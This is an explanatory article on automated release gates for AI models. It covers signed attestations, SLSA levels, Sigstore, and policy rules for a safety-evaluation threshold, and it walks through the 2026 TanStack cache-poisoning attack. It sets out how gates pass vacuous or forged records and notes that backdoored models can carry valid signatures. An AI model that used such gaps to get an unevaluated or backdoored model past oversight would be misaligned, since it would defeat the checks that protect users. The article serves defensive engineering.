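# Automated release gates for AI models: checking paperwork and checking evidence

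## What a release gate is and what it can check

A release gate is an automated check that software or an AI model must pass before it moves to the next stage on its way to users. People write the conditions in advance. For example, the tests must pass, two colleagues must approve the change, and a scanner must find no critical vulnerability. If the conditions are met, the software moves on, often without anyone looking at it. For an AI model, one condition may be a good enough result in a safety evaluation, a test in which evaluators send the model requests and score its answers.

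A gate can enforce only what its rule requires it to check. Requiring a signed safety report is different from requiring a good one, and neither requirement tests whether the reported evaluation took place.

### The route from source code to release

Programmers keep source code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. When a programmer proposes a change, a continuous integration (CI) system builds the program from the code and tests it. Later stages package the result and deploy it, which means installing it where customers will use it. Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias (2024), in *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe this series of stages as a CI/CD pipeline, where CD stands for continuous delivery or deployment. The artifact is the exact file or set of files up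 for release, which for ordinary software might be an installable package. For an AI model, it is mainly the weights, the numbers set by training.

Gates stand between the stages. On the code-hosting service GitHub, a common kind is the required status check. Outside systems report a state for each proposed change, and if the repository's owners have marked a check as required, nobody can merge the change into a protected branch until that check passes. GitHub's *Status checks* also documents two features that limit what a passing check can show. Anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check in it, and a skipped job reports "Success", so it does not block a merge even if the check is required.

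The second feature has a limit. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, skipping an entire workflow leaves its checks pending and blocks the merge, but a job skipped because of a condition counts as a success. The gate can therefore treat a safety test that never ran as one that passed. CircleCI, which runs a competing CI service, had also planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes. It dropped the plan because skipped jobs could then let people bypass required checks, according to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*.

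### Digests, signatures, attestations and policy-as-code

Many tests run outside the gate. The gate can rely on such a test only if it has a record of the test and a reason to trust that record.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing the file changes the digest. With a modern method, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. A digest therefore identifies a file's exact contents, whereas a name like "model-final" can stay the same when the contents change.

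A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. This check does not show whether the message is true.

A signature placed directly on a file conveys very little. It might mean "we built this" or "this is fit for use", and the signer and verifier have to agree on which. GitHub status marks convey similarly little. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact that makes the meaning explicit. *Software attestations*, from SLSA (an industry framework for protecting software from tampering), divides an attestation into a subject, which identifies the artifact, usually by its digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim about it. The signature shows only who created the attestation. One common claim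 is provenance, which covers where, how and from what source the artifact was made. But the shared attestation format maintained by the in-toto project allows claims about any aspect of software production, including test results.

Attestations save work by letting a release gate verify a signature instead of repeating a test. Google Cloud's Binary Authorization is a deployment gate of this kind for container images, which are programs packaged with what they need to run. After a regression test or a vulnerability scan, a signer, either an automated service or a person, signs the image's digest, and the gate verifies that signature at deployment. An AI lab has good reason to do the same, since evaluating a large model takes far more work than verifying a signature. However, the gate then depends on whoever signs.

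The last part of a release gate is its rule. Policy-as-code means writing release rules as programs that a machine evaluates. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) stresses that people can version and test these rules like any other code. According to its *Introduction*, Open Policy Agent, a widely used tool, takes structured data as input and returns a decision, which other software then enforces. In a CI example from Open Policy Agent, the rule treats a project's outside packages as faulty by default and lets the project proceed only when it counts zero violations. This default is sensible, but the rule catches only the violations that its author thought to define.

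### Why a model is harder to judge than a program

Most of these tools come from software supply-chain security, the effort to protect everything that goes into a program before it reaches its users. Chandramouli and colleagues cite the Solorigate attack, in which intruders compromised a single point in the delivery of software to multiple government agencies. Such attacks succeed because they arrive through legitimate channels, such as ordinary updates, that customers trust implicitly. Signatures and provenance replace some of that trust with evidence by helping customers confirm that a package came from the expected build system and that nobody swapped it on the way.

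The requirement that a model also behave acceptably comes from the written commitments of frontier AI labs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, which set out, among other things, the capabilities that would call for new safeguards. Occasionally a commitment contains a number that a machine could check. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry questions. The company's June 2026 framework still requires evaluations before public release but no longer states that limit (xAI, 2026). The final decision rests on an overall judgment of the evidence, so a program cannot make it.

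Engineers have begun to apply the supply-chain tools to models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs a model and ties it to the identity of the developer or automated workflow that produced it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim attributes some quality to it, such as a particular benchmark score. Ordinary software supply chains already use integrity and provenance claims. The Coalition adds property claims because machine-learning systems are hard to understand from the outside.

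Model weights are harder to review than source code. A reviewer may miss a line of source code that sends passwords to a stranger, but the line is there, and a reviewer who finds it can work out what the program will do. Weights are a very large collection of numbers, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading them. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate for language models that can allow, quarantine or block an artifact. They concede that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor, a harmful behavior that stays dormant until a rare trigger appears in the input. A backdoored model can have a correct digest and a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI also grants that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

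The remaining option is to run the model and score what it does. The evaluation therefore has to catch more than software tests usually do, since code review may catch what those tests miss. If a model's evaluation record is wrong, reviewers will not find the mistake by inspecting the weights.

### A 3% rule and how it shrinks

Suppose a lab wants to release a new model. The only condition in its safety policy is that the model complies with fewer than 3% of harmful requests in a safety evaluation. The evaluation has 1,000 of these requests, for things like working malware or instructions for making a poison. A grader marks each of the model's answers as compliance or refusal. The model passes only if 29 or fewer answers are marked as compliance.

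Now an engineer has to turn the sentence into a CI rule. The evaluation takes many hours on expensive processors, so nobody wants it inside a CI job that normally finishes in minutes. The safety team will run it on separate machines and upload a report. The engineer's task becomes "block the release until the safety evaluation is in". The team has not yet agreed on a format for the report, so the CI job has no score to look up, but it can look for a file. The rule that goes live is a single command:

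`test -e safety_eval`

The command succeeds if a file named safety_eval exists, even if the file is empty. Each step that led to this check was reasonable, and the lab's dashboard will now show a green mark beside "safety evaluation". But the check no longer involves the 3% figure, the harmful requests or the model itself.

Linux Foundation's *Security Checks* describes a real check of this kind for a software bill of materials (SBOM), the list of components inside a program. A project can pass because its latest release includes a file whose name contains "sbom". This is a quick, easy and useful way to survey habits across many projects, but it would be nearly worthless as a condition for release because it doesn't examine the list's contents.

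### Six kinds of check

Showing that a file exists falls far short of showing that a model is safe enough to release, and it helps to divide the checks between the two into six kinds: presence, authenticity, binding, content, execution and validity.

A presence check confirms that a record exists and is correctly formatted. It usefully catches forgotten records, but it would also pass a model that nobody has evaluated if an engineer had left a placeholder file behind while setting up the pipeline. Even a check on signatures can be only a presence check. Scorecard, a tool that grades the security practices of open-source projects, has a check for signed releases, and in January 2026 the contributor AdamKorcz (2026) proposed that it verify the signatures "instead of just detecting their presence". At the time, a project could earn 8 points for signed releases without that verification.

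An authenticity check confirms that an expected party signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. It blocks a report forged by someone without the key, but it can't detect a false statement signed by the right person. If the model complied with 210 of the 1,000 requests and a member of the safety team enters 21 by mistake, the signed record will show 2.1% instead of 21% and still pass the check. The Coalition for Secure AI openly accepts this limit. Under its approach, users decide whose claims to trust, and they trust an author less after a claim turns out to be false. That is a reasonable way to discipline suppliers who deliver often, but it comes too late for the release that relied on the false claim.

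A genuine report can also belong to the wrong model. A lab might evaluate its model in January, train it further in March and ship the March version with the January report. A binding check catches this by comparing the digest in the record with the digest of the files to be released, and by confirming that the record is current. GitHub applies the same idea to code. Checks on earlier commits, the saved versions of a project, do not satisfy the requirement for the latest one. Age matters even when the artifact stays the same. Chandramouli and colleagues note that recent vulnerability scans give better assurance than old ones because scanners are updated to detect new weaknesses, and Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* (2026), a draft design guide, recommends a time window to prevent reuse of stale results. But a gate that checks only authenticity and binding will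 release a model even if its current, genuine report records a compliance rate of 12%.

Only a content check reads the recorded result and compares it with the 3% limit. People easily overlook the need for this check because a signed report of a safety evaluation sounds like a report of success. Attested Delivery warns that a signed attestation proves a pass only if the rule inspects the field that holds the verdict. The signature proves only that the key's holder stated that the test ran, so the guide overstates the case when it says the attestation proves that the test ran. A script that writes "2.1%" into a correctly formatted report without contacting the model will pass a content check if the safety team's system signs its output.

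A gate can perform all four of these checks quickly with the record, the artifact's digest and a list of trusted keys. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a design that does so for AI agents trying to deploy software. A central service verifies each attestation's signature, its expiry time and an identifier that ties it to the request. The service then confirms that every required attestation has arrived and applies the release rule only to the verified data. This order makes sense because a score from an unverified signer should not count. The remaining checks need evidence from outside the record.

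An execution check confirms that the evaluation ran as recorded, with the stated model, 1,000 requests, settings and answers. But the party being examined usually supplies the evidence. For software builds, Chandramouli and colleagues want the evidence to come from a process that is more trusted or more isolated than the build itself, and the signature to come from a component outside the developers' control. They also call tamper-proof records of test runs an important goal, but leave them outside the scope of their guide. A lab could ask someone else to repeat the evaluation, or run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can sign a statement of what code it ran. Even if one of these methods confirms the 2.1% result, the 1,000 requests may have been blunt ones that any recent model refuses. The gate would then release the model even if it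 answers half the time when users present the same requests as fiction.

A test is valid if it measures the risk that the rule exists to limit. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes an earlier xAI framework, which had the same limit of 1 in 20, for not specifying whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The number alone doesn't show whether the test is valid, because one model could fall well under the limit on plain requests and far over it on jailbreaks. People have to judge validity from what they know of how attackers behave and how the model will reach its users. Software can at most confirm that a named reviewer approved the test for this purpose. Even a valid test covers only the risk that the rule names. The lab's model might refuse nearly every harmful request, including jailbreaks,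 and still break into other companies' computers when a user gives it a harmless task and internet access. That model would pass because the rule doesn't cover such break-ins.

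## How a gate reads a signed record

The lab's 3% rule became only a file check partly because the safety team had not agreed on a format for its report. A signed attestation solves that problem with fixed fields, so a program can look up who signed it, which model it concerns and how the model scored. But a rule can use only the fields that the format provides and the signer fills in, and a correctly signed test record may contain no score.

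### The layers of an attestation

DevGuard, a software security project, compares an in-toto attestation to an envelope with a letter inside. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* lists the envelope's three fields: the payload, the payload type and the signatures. The payload is the letter, encoded as a string of characters. The payload type identifies the letter's format, and each signature comes with an identifier for the key that made it.

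A program can verify the signature on a record without reading the record's contents, so one tool can check signatures on build records, vulnerability scans and safety evaluations. The danger is that the tool checks nothing else. Cosign, a widely used program for signing and verifying software, had a flaw of this kind until 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-39395* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, cosign could print "Verified OK" for a signed attestation whose contents were malformed or made a different type of claim from the one the user had asked about. Versions 3.0.6 and 2.6.3 fixed the flaw.

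The in-toto project calls the letter a statement. In its *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a predicate type as well as a subject and a predicate. The subject lists one or more artifacts, each with a digest and an optional name. Software matches artifacts purely by digest, so the name can be anything. A record may give several digests of one file, computed by different methods, and a match on any of them is enough, so the signer and the gate have to agree on which methods to accept. Researchers have made pairs of different files with the same digest under older methods such as MD5, and a gate that still accepts MD5 could match a record to the wrong file.

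The predicate type determines which fields the predicate has. The signer may leave out the predicate if the type expresses the whole claim. For example, a lab could define a type that means "passed the safety evaluation" and sign statements of that type with no predicate, and those statements would be correctly formatted.

### Who signed it

Traditionally, a team keeps one private key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign as the team. Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with proof of identity at the moment of signing. People call this keyless signing, although it still uses keys.

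Suppose an automated workflow on GitHub runs the lab's safety evaluation. When it finishes, the signing program creates a new key pair and gets a token from GitHub that names the workflow. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. The program signs the record with the private key, then deletes that key. According to Sigstore, the record's digest, the signature and the certificate then go into Rekor, a log that allows additions but no changes. Months later, a verifier can use the log entry to confirm that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

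This spares developers from guarding keys, and many have adopted it. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million signatures within 13 months of Sigstore's public release in 2021 and lists the main Python, Java and JavaScript package registries among Sigstore's users.

Almost anyone with a Google or GitHub account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so a valid signature means little until the gate checks that the certificate contains the expected identity. A thief can also sign with a stolen identity. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio might issue unauthorized certificates if someone compromises an account or the service that verifies it. The public logs make such a theft detectable, but only if someone at the lab checks them for signatures that the lab did not make.

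The gate's author must also decide how precisely to specify the expected identity. For a GitHub workflow, the certificate names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag (a label for one version of the code). *Verify in a release gate*, a guide for cilock, which creates and checks attestations, recommends requiring the exact workflow file on the main branch, so that a copy of the workflow in someone else's repository does not count. But an exact match can cause false alarms. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested a rule that raises an alert whenever a package's full signing identity changes. The rule flagged 75.8% of packages with at least two keyless-signed releases, largely because each certificate named a branch or tag. The lab can avoid this by always running its evaluation from the same branch.

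### What a test-result record leaves out

The in-toto project maintains a ready-made predicate for test results. Filled in for the lab's evaluation, with the formatting simplified, it might look like this:

```
subject:         digest of the model's files
predicateType:   test-result
predicate:
  result:          PASSED
  configuration:   harmful-requests.json
  url:             link to the evaluation dashboard
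  passedTests:     [harmful_requests]
  warnedTests:     []
  failedTests:     []
```

The in-toto code library defines only these six predicate fields for the format. The result is the overall verdict. The configuration refers to the files that set up the test, the link leads to a page about the run, and the three lists contain test names.

The record has no field for the number of requests, how many the model complied with, what it answered, who or what graded the answers, when the run took place, or what limit was applied. If someone on the safety team set the evaluation script to pass anything under 5%, a model with a 4% compliance rate gets a signed `PASSED`. A gate that looks for that word is then applying the limit set by whoever last edited the script, instead of the 3% limit. The link does not help much because it is ordinary text with no digest, and the page behind it can change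 or vanish after the signing.

The format is reasonable for ordinary software, where a programmer mostly wants to know which test failed and can rerun a small test in seconds. But for a safety evaluation, the count is the main result, and a second run is expensive. In-toto lets anyone define a new predicate type. Suppose the lab defines one called `safety-eval`, with fields for the number of requests the model complied with, the number it refused and the time the run finished.

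### From a presence check to a rule with a limit

The lab's first attempt at a rule for these records might be:

```
allow if there is a record r with
    r.type == "safety-eval"
```

This is the old file check in a new format. It would accept a record from anyone, about any model, with any score. A rule that enforces the policy is longer:

```
default: block

allow if there is a record r with
    r.type == "safety-eval"
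    r.signer == the safety team's evaluation workflow
    r.subject == digest of the files to be released
    r.finished is in the past 14 days
    r.complied and r.refused are whole numbers, 0 or more
    r.complied + r.refused == 1000
    r.complied < 30

allow if there is a waiver w with
    w.signer == the head of safety
    w.subject == digest of the files to be released
    w.expires is in the future
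```

The signer line keeps out records from strangers and from colleagues who were only testing the pipeline. The gate has to take the signer's identity from the verified certificate rather than from a name inside the letter, since anyone can type "safety team" there.

The gate uses the subject line to reject a record of another model. It must compute the digest itself from the files it is about to release. If it took the digest from a form that an engineer filled in, the engineer could paste in the digest of last month's model, and the old record would match.

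The date line prevents reuse of an old record. Even if the digest matches, the safety team may have fixed a mistake in the grader or added harder requests since the run. The right window depends on how often the team makes such changes, and 14 days is only a guess. The rule counts from when the run finished rather than from the signing time that Sigstore records, because signing an old result again would give it a new log entry. The signing time is still useful against backdating, so a stricter version would also require the log entry to appear within an hour of the run finishing.

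The two lines that check for whole numbers and a total of 1,000 keep the gate from passing a failed or incomplete evaluation. Suppose the evaluation crashes and writes `null`, meaning "no value", in place of the number of compliant answers. In Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, `null` sorts below every number, so a rule that checks only whether the count is less than 30 would pass the record. The same rule would pass a run that stopped after 400 requests with 12 compliant answers, even though the model was on course to reach the limit of 30 by request 1,000.

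*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes how a verifier written by Hill passed a false summary. The verifier recomputes a project's headline numbers from its evidence files. An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, submitted a summary that gave the number of verdicts as 9,999 when the evidence contained 3. D'Erme had replaced the evidence file with the four characters `null` and updated its digest to match. The verifier had no data from which to recompute the numbers, so it found no mismatch and reported a pass. Hill calls this a vacuous pass, meaning that a verifier accepts something without making the comparison it exists to make.

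A missing record can produce the same result. Many people would instead write the lab's policy as "block if a record shows 30 or more compliant answers", which would let a model through if it had no record at all. The line `default: block` prevents this by blocking the release when there is no record. Cosign once had a similar flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-35929 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions before 1.10.1 could report success when an image had no attestation of the requested type, as long as it had a validly signed attestation of some other type. One public image that had a vulnerability scan but no list of components passed a check for that list.

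Even the longer rule requires only one passing record, so a team that ran the evaluation five times and got 41, 35, 33, 31 and 28 compliant answers could submit only the fifth record. The lab might instead require every record for this model to pass, but then the team could get a blocked model released by deleting the failing records. To prevent both, the lab needs a list of every run that the workflow started, stored where the safety team cannot remove entries.

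The last part of the rule covers waivers, since gates sometimes block releases that should go out and people then write exceptions. Santos-Grueiro studied one such gate, an optional setting in pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. The setting refuses any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. It blocks version 6.3.1 of a popular package called semver, a security fix that a maintainer published by hand, and Santos-Grueiro found 994 public repositories with an exemption for that version. This exemption is sensible because it lets in one known fix. An exception that covers everything is bad because an engineer adds it under pressure and, as cilock warns, it becomes permanent. The lab's waiver covers one exact set of files and expires, so a retrained model needs a new one.

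Only one line, `r.complied < 30`, concerns what the model does. Changing that number to 60 would undo the policy but leave every signature valid, so cilock's gate also requires a signature on the rule itself. The lab should not let the team that wants the release approve changes to the rule.

The lab should also test the rule with records that it ought to reject. Hill studied a verifier whose code had 112 places where it could refuse a submission. He deleted these refusals one at a time and ran all the tests after each deletion. For 75 of the 112, every test still passed, so nobody would have noticed if the refusal had stopped working. Fixing the four defects he had found by hand barely helped, raising the number of refusals protected by a test from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. Writing a test for each refusal eventually protected all of them. Hill measured only one verifier, his own, but the method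 takes little enough work for any lab to copy. To test its rule this way, the lab would need about ten bad records, each failing on exactly one line.

### One verdict in place of the evidence

A hospital that wants to run the lab's model on its own computers could apply the same rule, but it would need the lab's records, and the lab may not want to share details of its harmful requests. With a verification summary, one party, the verifier, checks the artifact and its attestations against a policy and signs the verdict. Everyone else reads that verdict instead of the records.

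SLSA's *Verification summary* specifies a record that lists the verifier, the time, the artifact, the policy and the result, which is either `PASSED` or `FAILED`. SLSA designed the record mainly to report SLSA levels, which grade how well a build resists tampering, but a verifier can add its own values, such as one for a safety policy.

The hospital needs only one rule and the name of one verifier it trusts, instead of a copy of the lab's whole system, and the lab keeps its test set private. A competent outside verifier might also check the records more carefully than the hospital would.

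In exchange, the hospital can no longer check for itself whether the model complied with 2 requests or 29, or whether the verifier forgot the date line. The verifier may list the attestations it relied on, each with its digest, so that an auditor could request those exact records later, but SLSA makes this list optional. SLSA also requires the policy's address but not its digest, so the text at that address could change after the signing. A careful customer would insist on both the list and the policy's digest. SLSA does require consumers to accept only particular pairs of signer and verifier, because otherwise one company could sign a verdict in another's name.

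The value of a pass also depends on how the verifier reaches it. Gradle's *Evaluating Policies* documents a commercial product that issues these summaries automatically. The product gives `PASSED` if the artifact satisfies all *applicable* policies. Read literally, this rule would pass an artifact to which no policy applies, which is Hill's vacuous pass again. The product also generates unsigned summaries when nobody has configured a signing key, and a gate that only checks whether a summary exists would accept them.

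### Signed models and a gate for them

The AI versions of these tools use the same layers. A model consists of many files, including the weights, settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. The Coalition for Secure AI advises against signing each file separately, because users would have to fetch and verify many signatures, and the files could get out of sync. It recommends the format of the OpenSSF model-signing project, the tool that Sigstore announced. In that format, every file's digest is listed in one manifest, which is signed as an in-toto statement. To verify the model, a program recomputes the digest of each file on disk and accepts the signature as valid only if all the digests match the manifest.

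The tool avoids the most common mistake with keyless signatures, which is accepting a valid signature from anyone. In Sigstore's examples, the person verifying a model must specify the signer's expected identity and the service that confirms it, so a signature from anyone else fails. According to the Coalition, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025.

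The Coalition advises producers to sign a model as soon as it exists, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It advises consumers to verify the model as late as possible, ideally just before loading it into memory. If a model passes the lab's gate on Monday and the servers load its files on Friday, the servers should therefore compare the digest again.

The Coalition describes three levels of maturity for model signing. Only the third includes structured claims about a model's properties and automated policies that read them. Even then, someone still has to write the rule that sets the limit.

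Labs and users also change models after they have been signed. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. The quantized model is a different file with a different digest, and often someone other than the original developer makes it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They found that none included all the information an outsider would need to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file, partly because the common file format has no field for the software environment.

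Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. When they followed only the published descriptions, they could not reproduce any file of the most common type. After they supplied two settings that the descriptions had omitted, seven of the eight files they targeted came out identical on one common type of processor. Better records would therefore make many more of these files reproducible, but would not show whether the original weights were safe.

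The subject line in the lab's rule already handles quantization, though bluntly. If the safety team evaluates the full model and the lab tries to ship a quantized one, the digests differ and the gate blocks the release. It is right to do so because quantization changes the weights and may change which requests the model refuses, so the lab should evaluate the files it will ship.

Tan and colleagues offer the fullest design for a gate of this kind, aimed at teams that download models as well as teams that train their own. They divide the claims about a model into two groups. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, training settings and type of processor used to make it, along with the times and outputs of the run. Release claims cover how to use it safely: its identity and file format, any program code packed in with the weights, the results of security scans and evaluations,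 and the permissions it needs. Developers sign the training claims through Sigstore and bind them to the model's digest.

The gate checks the format of the claims, verifies any signatures and scans the files. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records why. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model with unsigned claims and a file format that can run hidden code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If the team also loads the model in an isolated test environment and sees it contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

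Quarantine would improve the lab's rule, which treats a late report and a 12% compliance rate the same way, although the first calls for a reminder and the second for more training. But the design doesn't give the gate the score that the lab needs to compare with 3%. Its evaluation claim consists of "minimal checks (sanity tests, regression/smoke tests) and their hashes". A smoke test is a quick trial to see whether something works at all, and a hash is a digest, so the gate can't read a score from the hash of a test report. In their position paper, Tan and colleagues list the attacks they intend to try and the delays they intend to measure, but they report no results, so nobody yet knows how many bad models the gate would stop or how many good ones it would hold up.

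### How often anyone verifies

Signatures protect users only if someone checks them, and the few measurements of whether anyone does are discouraging. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) copied six research software projects and added signatures, attestations, component lists or security notices to most of the copies. Some of the signatures came from the wrong party, as they would in an attack. Shan then asked AI coding assistants to install the software and logged what they did. In 9 of 1,920 trials, the assistants opened one of these records before installing. They never ran a command to verify one, and neither did three more capable models in a further 216 trials.

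Shan asked the assistants only to install the software, so a request to verify it first might have changed the result. But people usually ask only for installation, and the approval step before each command in half of the main setups did not lead to any verification. Shan concludes that the program that runs the assistant has to verify the software. The same reasoning favors a release gate over a policy of asking engineers to look at the records.

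People also have trouble checking signed records. When someone views a package's page on npm, the main JavaScript registry, the website confirms that the source code named in the package's provenance still exists. Users have to run a separate command to verify the attestation itself, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*. In samples of regularly updated packages, Santos-Grueiro found provenance on at least one release for only 43% of those on npm and 40% of those on PyPI, the Python registry. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) cites several earlier measurements in which missing or faulty signatures were common.

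Automatic verification can be shallow. The pnpm setting ranks releases by the kind of evidence they have and refuses a drop in rank, without checking whether the evidence names the right signer. Santos-Grueiro tested it against real attacks in which attackers had used stolen accounts to publish malicious versions of packages. The setting flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have gotten 15 of them through by adding their own evidence. It can detect a drop only if earlier releases had evidence, which was true of 17.5% of the attacked packages in a larger census. It also blocked the latest version of 1.6% of the most popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones, mostly because of legitimate fixes to older versions. Those rates are modest, but such blocks explain why exemptions exist.

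### What a presence check is good for

Presence checks are still worth having despite these weaknesses. An engineer can write them in an afternoon, they run in a moment, and they don't require agreement on limits. They also catch the most common failure, in which nobody did the evaluation because everybody thought somebody else had.

VirtusLab's *Policy-as-code*, a guide for companies whose programmers use AI, recommends that each AI-assisted change have a record of the model used, the time, a description of the context and the person who approved it, and that the CI system fail the build if a field is missing. The approver's name matters most, because someone who has to put their name on a safety report has a reason to read it first, and the company knows whom to ask if the report turns out to be false.

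Presence checks are also a good way to start, because a gate that is too strict at first may not last. VirtusLab advises that about 95% of existing changes should pass a company's first rule, since developers will override and eventually disable a rule that fails half of them. cilock similarly recommends running a new gate for at least two weeks without blocking anything. During that time, the lab would learn which teams produce no records, and it could fix that before arguing over the 14-day window.

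The check misleads people when they read more into it than it contains. VirtusLab imagines a company where 75% of changes come with the required disclosures, and where an automated check raises "compliance" to 100%. That 100% would only be the share of changes with something typed in each box. A lab can avoid this confusion just by changing the label on its dashboard from "safety evaluation" to "safety report received".

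## Two 2026 cases in which valid-looking records misled

A rule can check every field of a record and still let through a bad release if something went wrong before anyone signed the record. In a well-documented case from May 2026, attackers got the release system of TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, to publish malware with genuine signatures. In March 2026, an anonymous accuser alleged that Delve, a company that helps others obtain security certificates, was supplying made-up evidence and pre-written audit conclusions, which Delve denies.

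### How TanStack's release system came to sign malware

TanStack publishes its packages on npm using trusted publishing, in which npm accepts new versions from a GitHub workflow the project has registered, so no maintainer has to keep a publishing password. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived identity token, which is enough both to publish a package and to get its provenance signed through Sigstore.

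According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attackers began by proposing a code change, as anyone can with an open-source project. To measure how each proposal would affect the size of TanStack's packages, an automated job ran the proposed code before a maintainer had looked at it. The job's author had foreseen some of the danger and limited the job's permissions, but the limits did not cover the cache, a shared store of downloaded files that later jobs reuse to save time. The attackers' code left altered files there. The attackers then removed the changes from their proposal and closed it.

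About eight hours later, maintainers merged two unrelated fixes, and each merge started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files from the cache and ran them. The malicious code took the workflow's identity token and used it to publish directly to npm. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on May 11, it published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests before it had failed.

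The malicious versions came with valid provenance that correctly named the repository, the workflow and the main branch. According to SLSA, these attestations were indistinguishable from those on legitimate TanStack packages. The attackers had not stolen a maintainer's npm credentials, and OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that they had not modified the release workflow either.

When someone installed an infected version, the malware collected passwords and access keys from the computer and used them to infect other packages that the victim maintained. SLSA counts more than 170 packages infected this way, including some from the AI company Mistral. The attack also affected Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not reach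 its customers' production systems.

An outside researcher reported the attack publicly about half an hour after the first malicious version appeared. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from that report. Removing the packages took longer, because npm does not let a project withdraw a version that other packages depend on. TanStack had to mark the versions as unsafe and wait for npm's staff to take them down.

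### What SLSA's build levels promise

Several reports described the packages as carrying "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". If that were right, the attackers would have defeated the highest build level that SLSA defines. SLSA disputes it, and the disagreement turns on what the levels require. SLSA's *Build* defines them roughly as follows:

| Level | What the build must provide | What it takes to fake the record |
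|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance, which may be incomplete or unsigned | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Provenance that a hosted build platform generates and signs | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| 3 | The same, from a platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | A flaw that most attackers could not exploit |

A hosted build platform is a service such as GitHub Actions, as opposed to a programmer's laptop. Level 2 protects against attacks such as impostor packages, because an attacker who uploads one cannot produce signed provenance that ties it to the genuine project's repository. But level 2 does not require the platform to prevent one build from affecting another, or to prevent a build from accessing the signing identity.

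At level 3, SLSA's specification requires that one build not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses, influence the environment of a later build, or access the platform's signing secrets. The TanStack attack broke all three conditions. npm's standard provenance reaches only level 2, so the attackers got past a level 2 system that lacked the level 3 protections. SLSA has an interest in defending its top level, but its specification does list cache poisoning as something that a level 3 platform must prevent.

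The mistake is easy to make because you can't tell the level from a signature. SLSA recommends the same provenance contents at every level, and the level describes the platform that produced the provenance. A verifier is supposed to keep its own list of build platforms, with the highest level at which it trusts each one. The specification's example includes a builder with a claimed level of 3 that the verifier trusts only to level 2. Someone has to examine each platform before adding it to the list, and a gate that checks only for valid provenance skips that step.

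According to the specification, level 3 ensures only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". If a project deliberately includes a dangerous program in its build, a level 3 platform will build it and sign accurate provenance for it. Level 3 does not cover malicious insiders at the platform or the other packages that a program depends on. On GitHub, a project currently reaches level 3 by handing its build to a shared workflow written by others, so its users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

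SLSA does not cover TanStack's original mistake, which was to let a stranger's code run with the project's privileges. A level 3 platform would have blocked the route through the cache but would not have made the size-measuring job safe. Attackers have used the same mistake elsewhere to steal publishing credentials.

### Which remedies would have worked

The most obvious remedy, an expected-builder rule, would have passed all 84 malicious versions. Such a rule accepts a package only if the provenance names the project's usual builder, repository and workflow, and, as SLSA points out, the malicious versions did come from these. The signer line in the lab's 3% rule has the same weakness. If attackers reached the safety team's evaluation workflow by a similar route, they could produce a record with the right signer, the right digest, a recent date and any counts they liked.

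Comparing a release with earlier ones does not help either. The pnpm setting that rejects releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones does not block a malicious release whose evidence is just as strong. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers, and the setting's rule flags none of them.

SLSA has also begun to define records of how source code was reviewed, which would make it harder for an attacker to get bad code into a repository. The TanStack attackers didn't need to do that. Their code stayed out of the main branch, and the two fixes that started the release workflow were genuine, so a check of the source code's history would probably have passed too.

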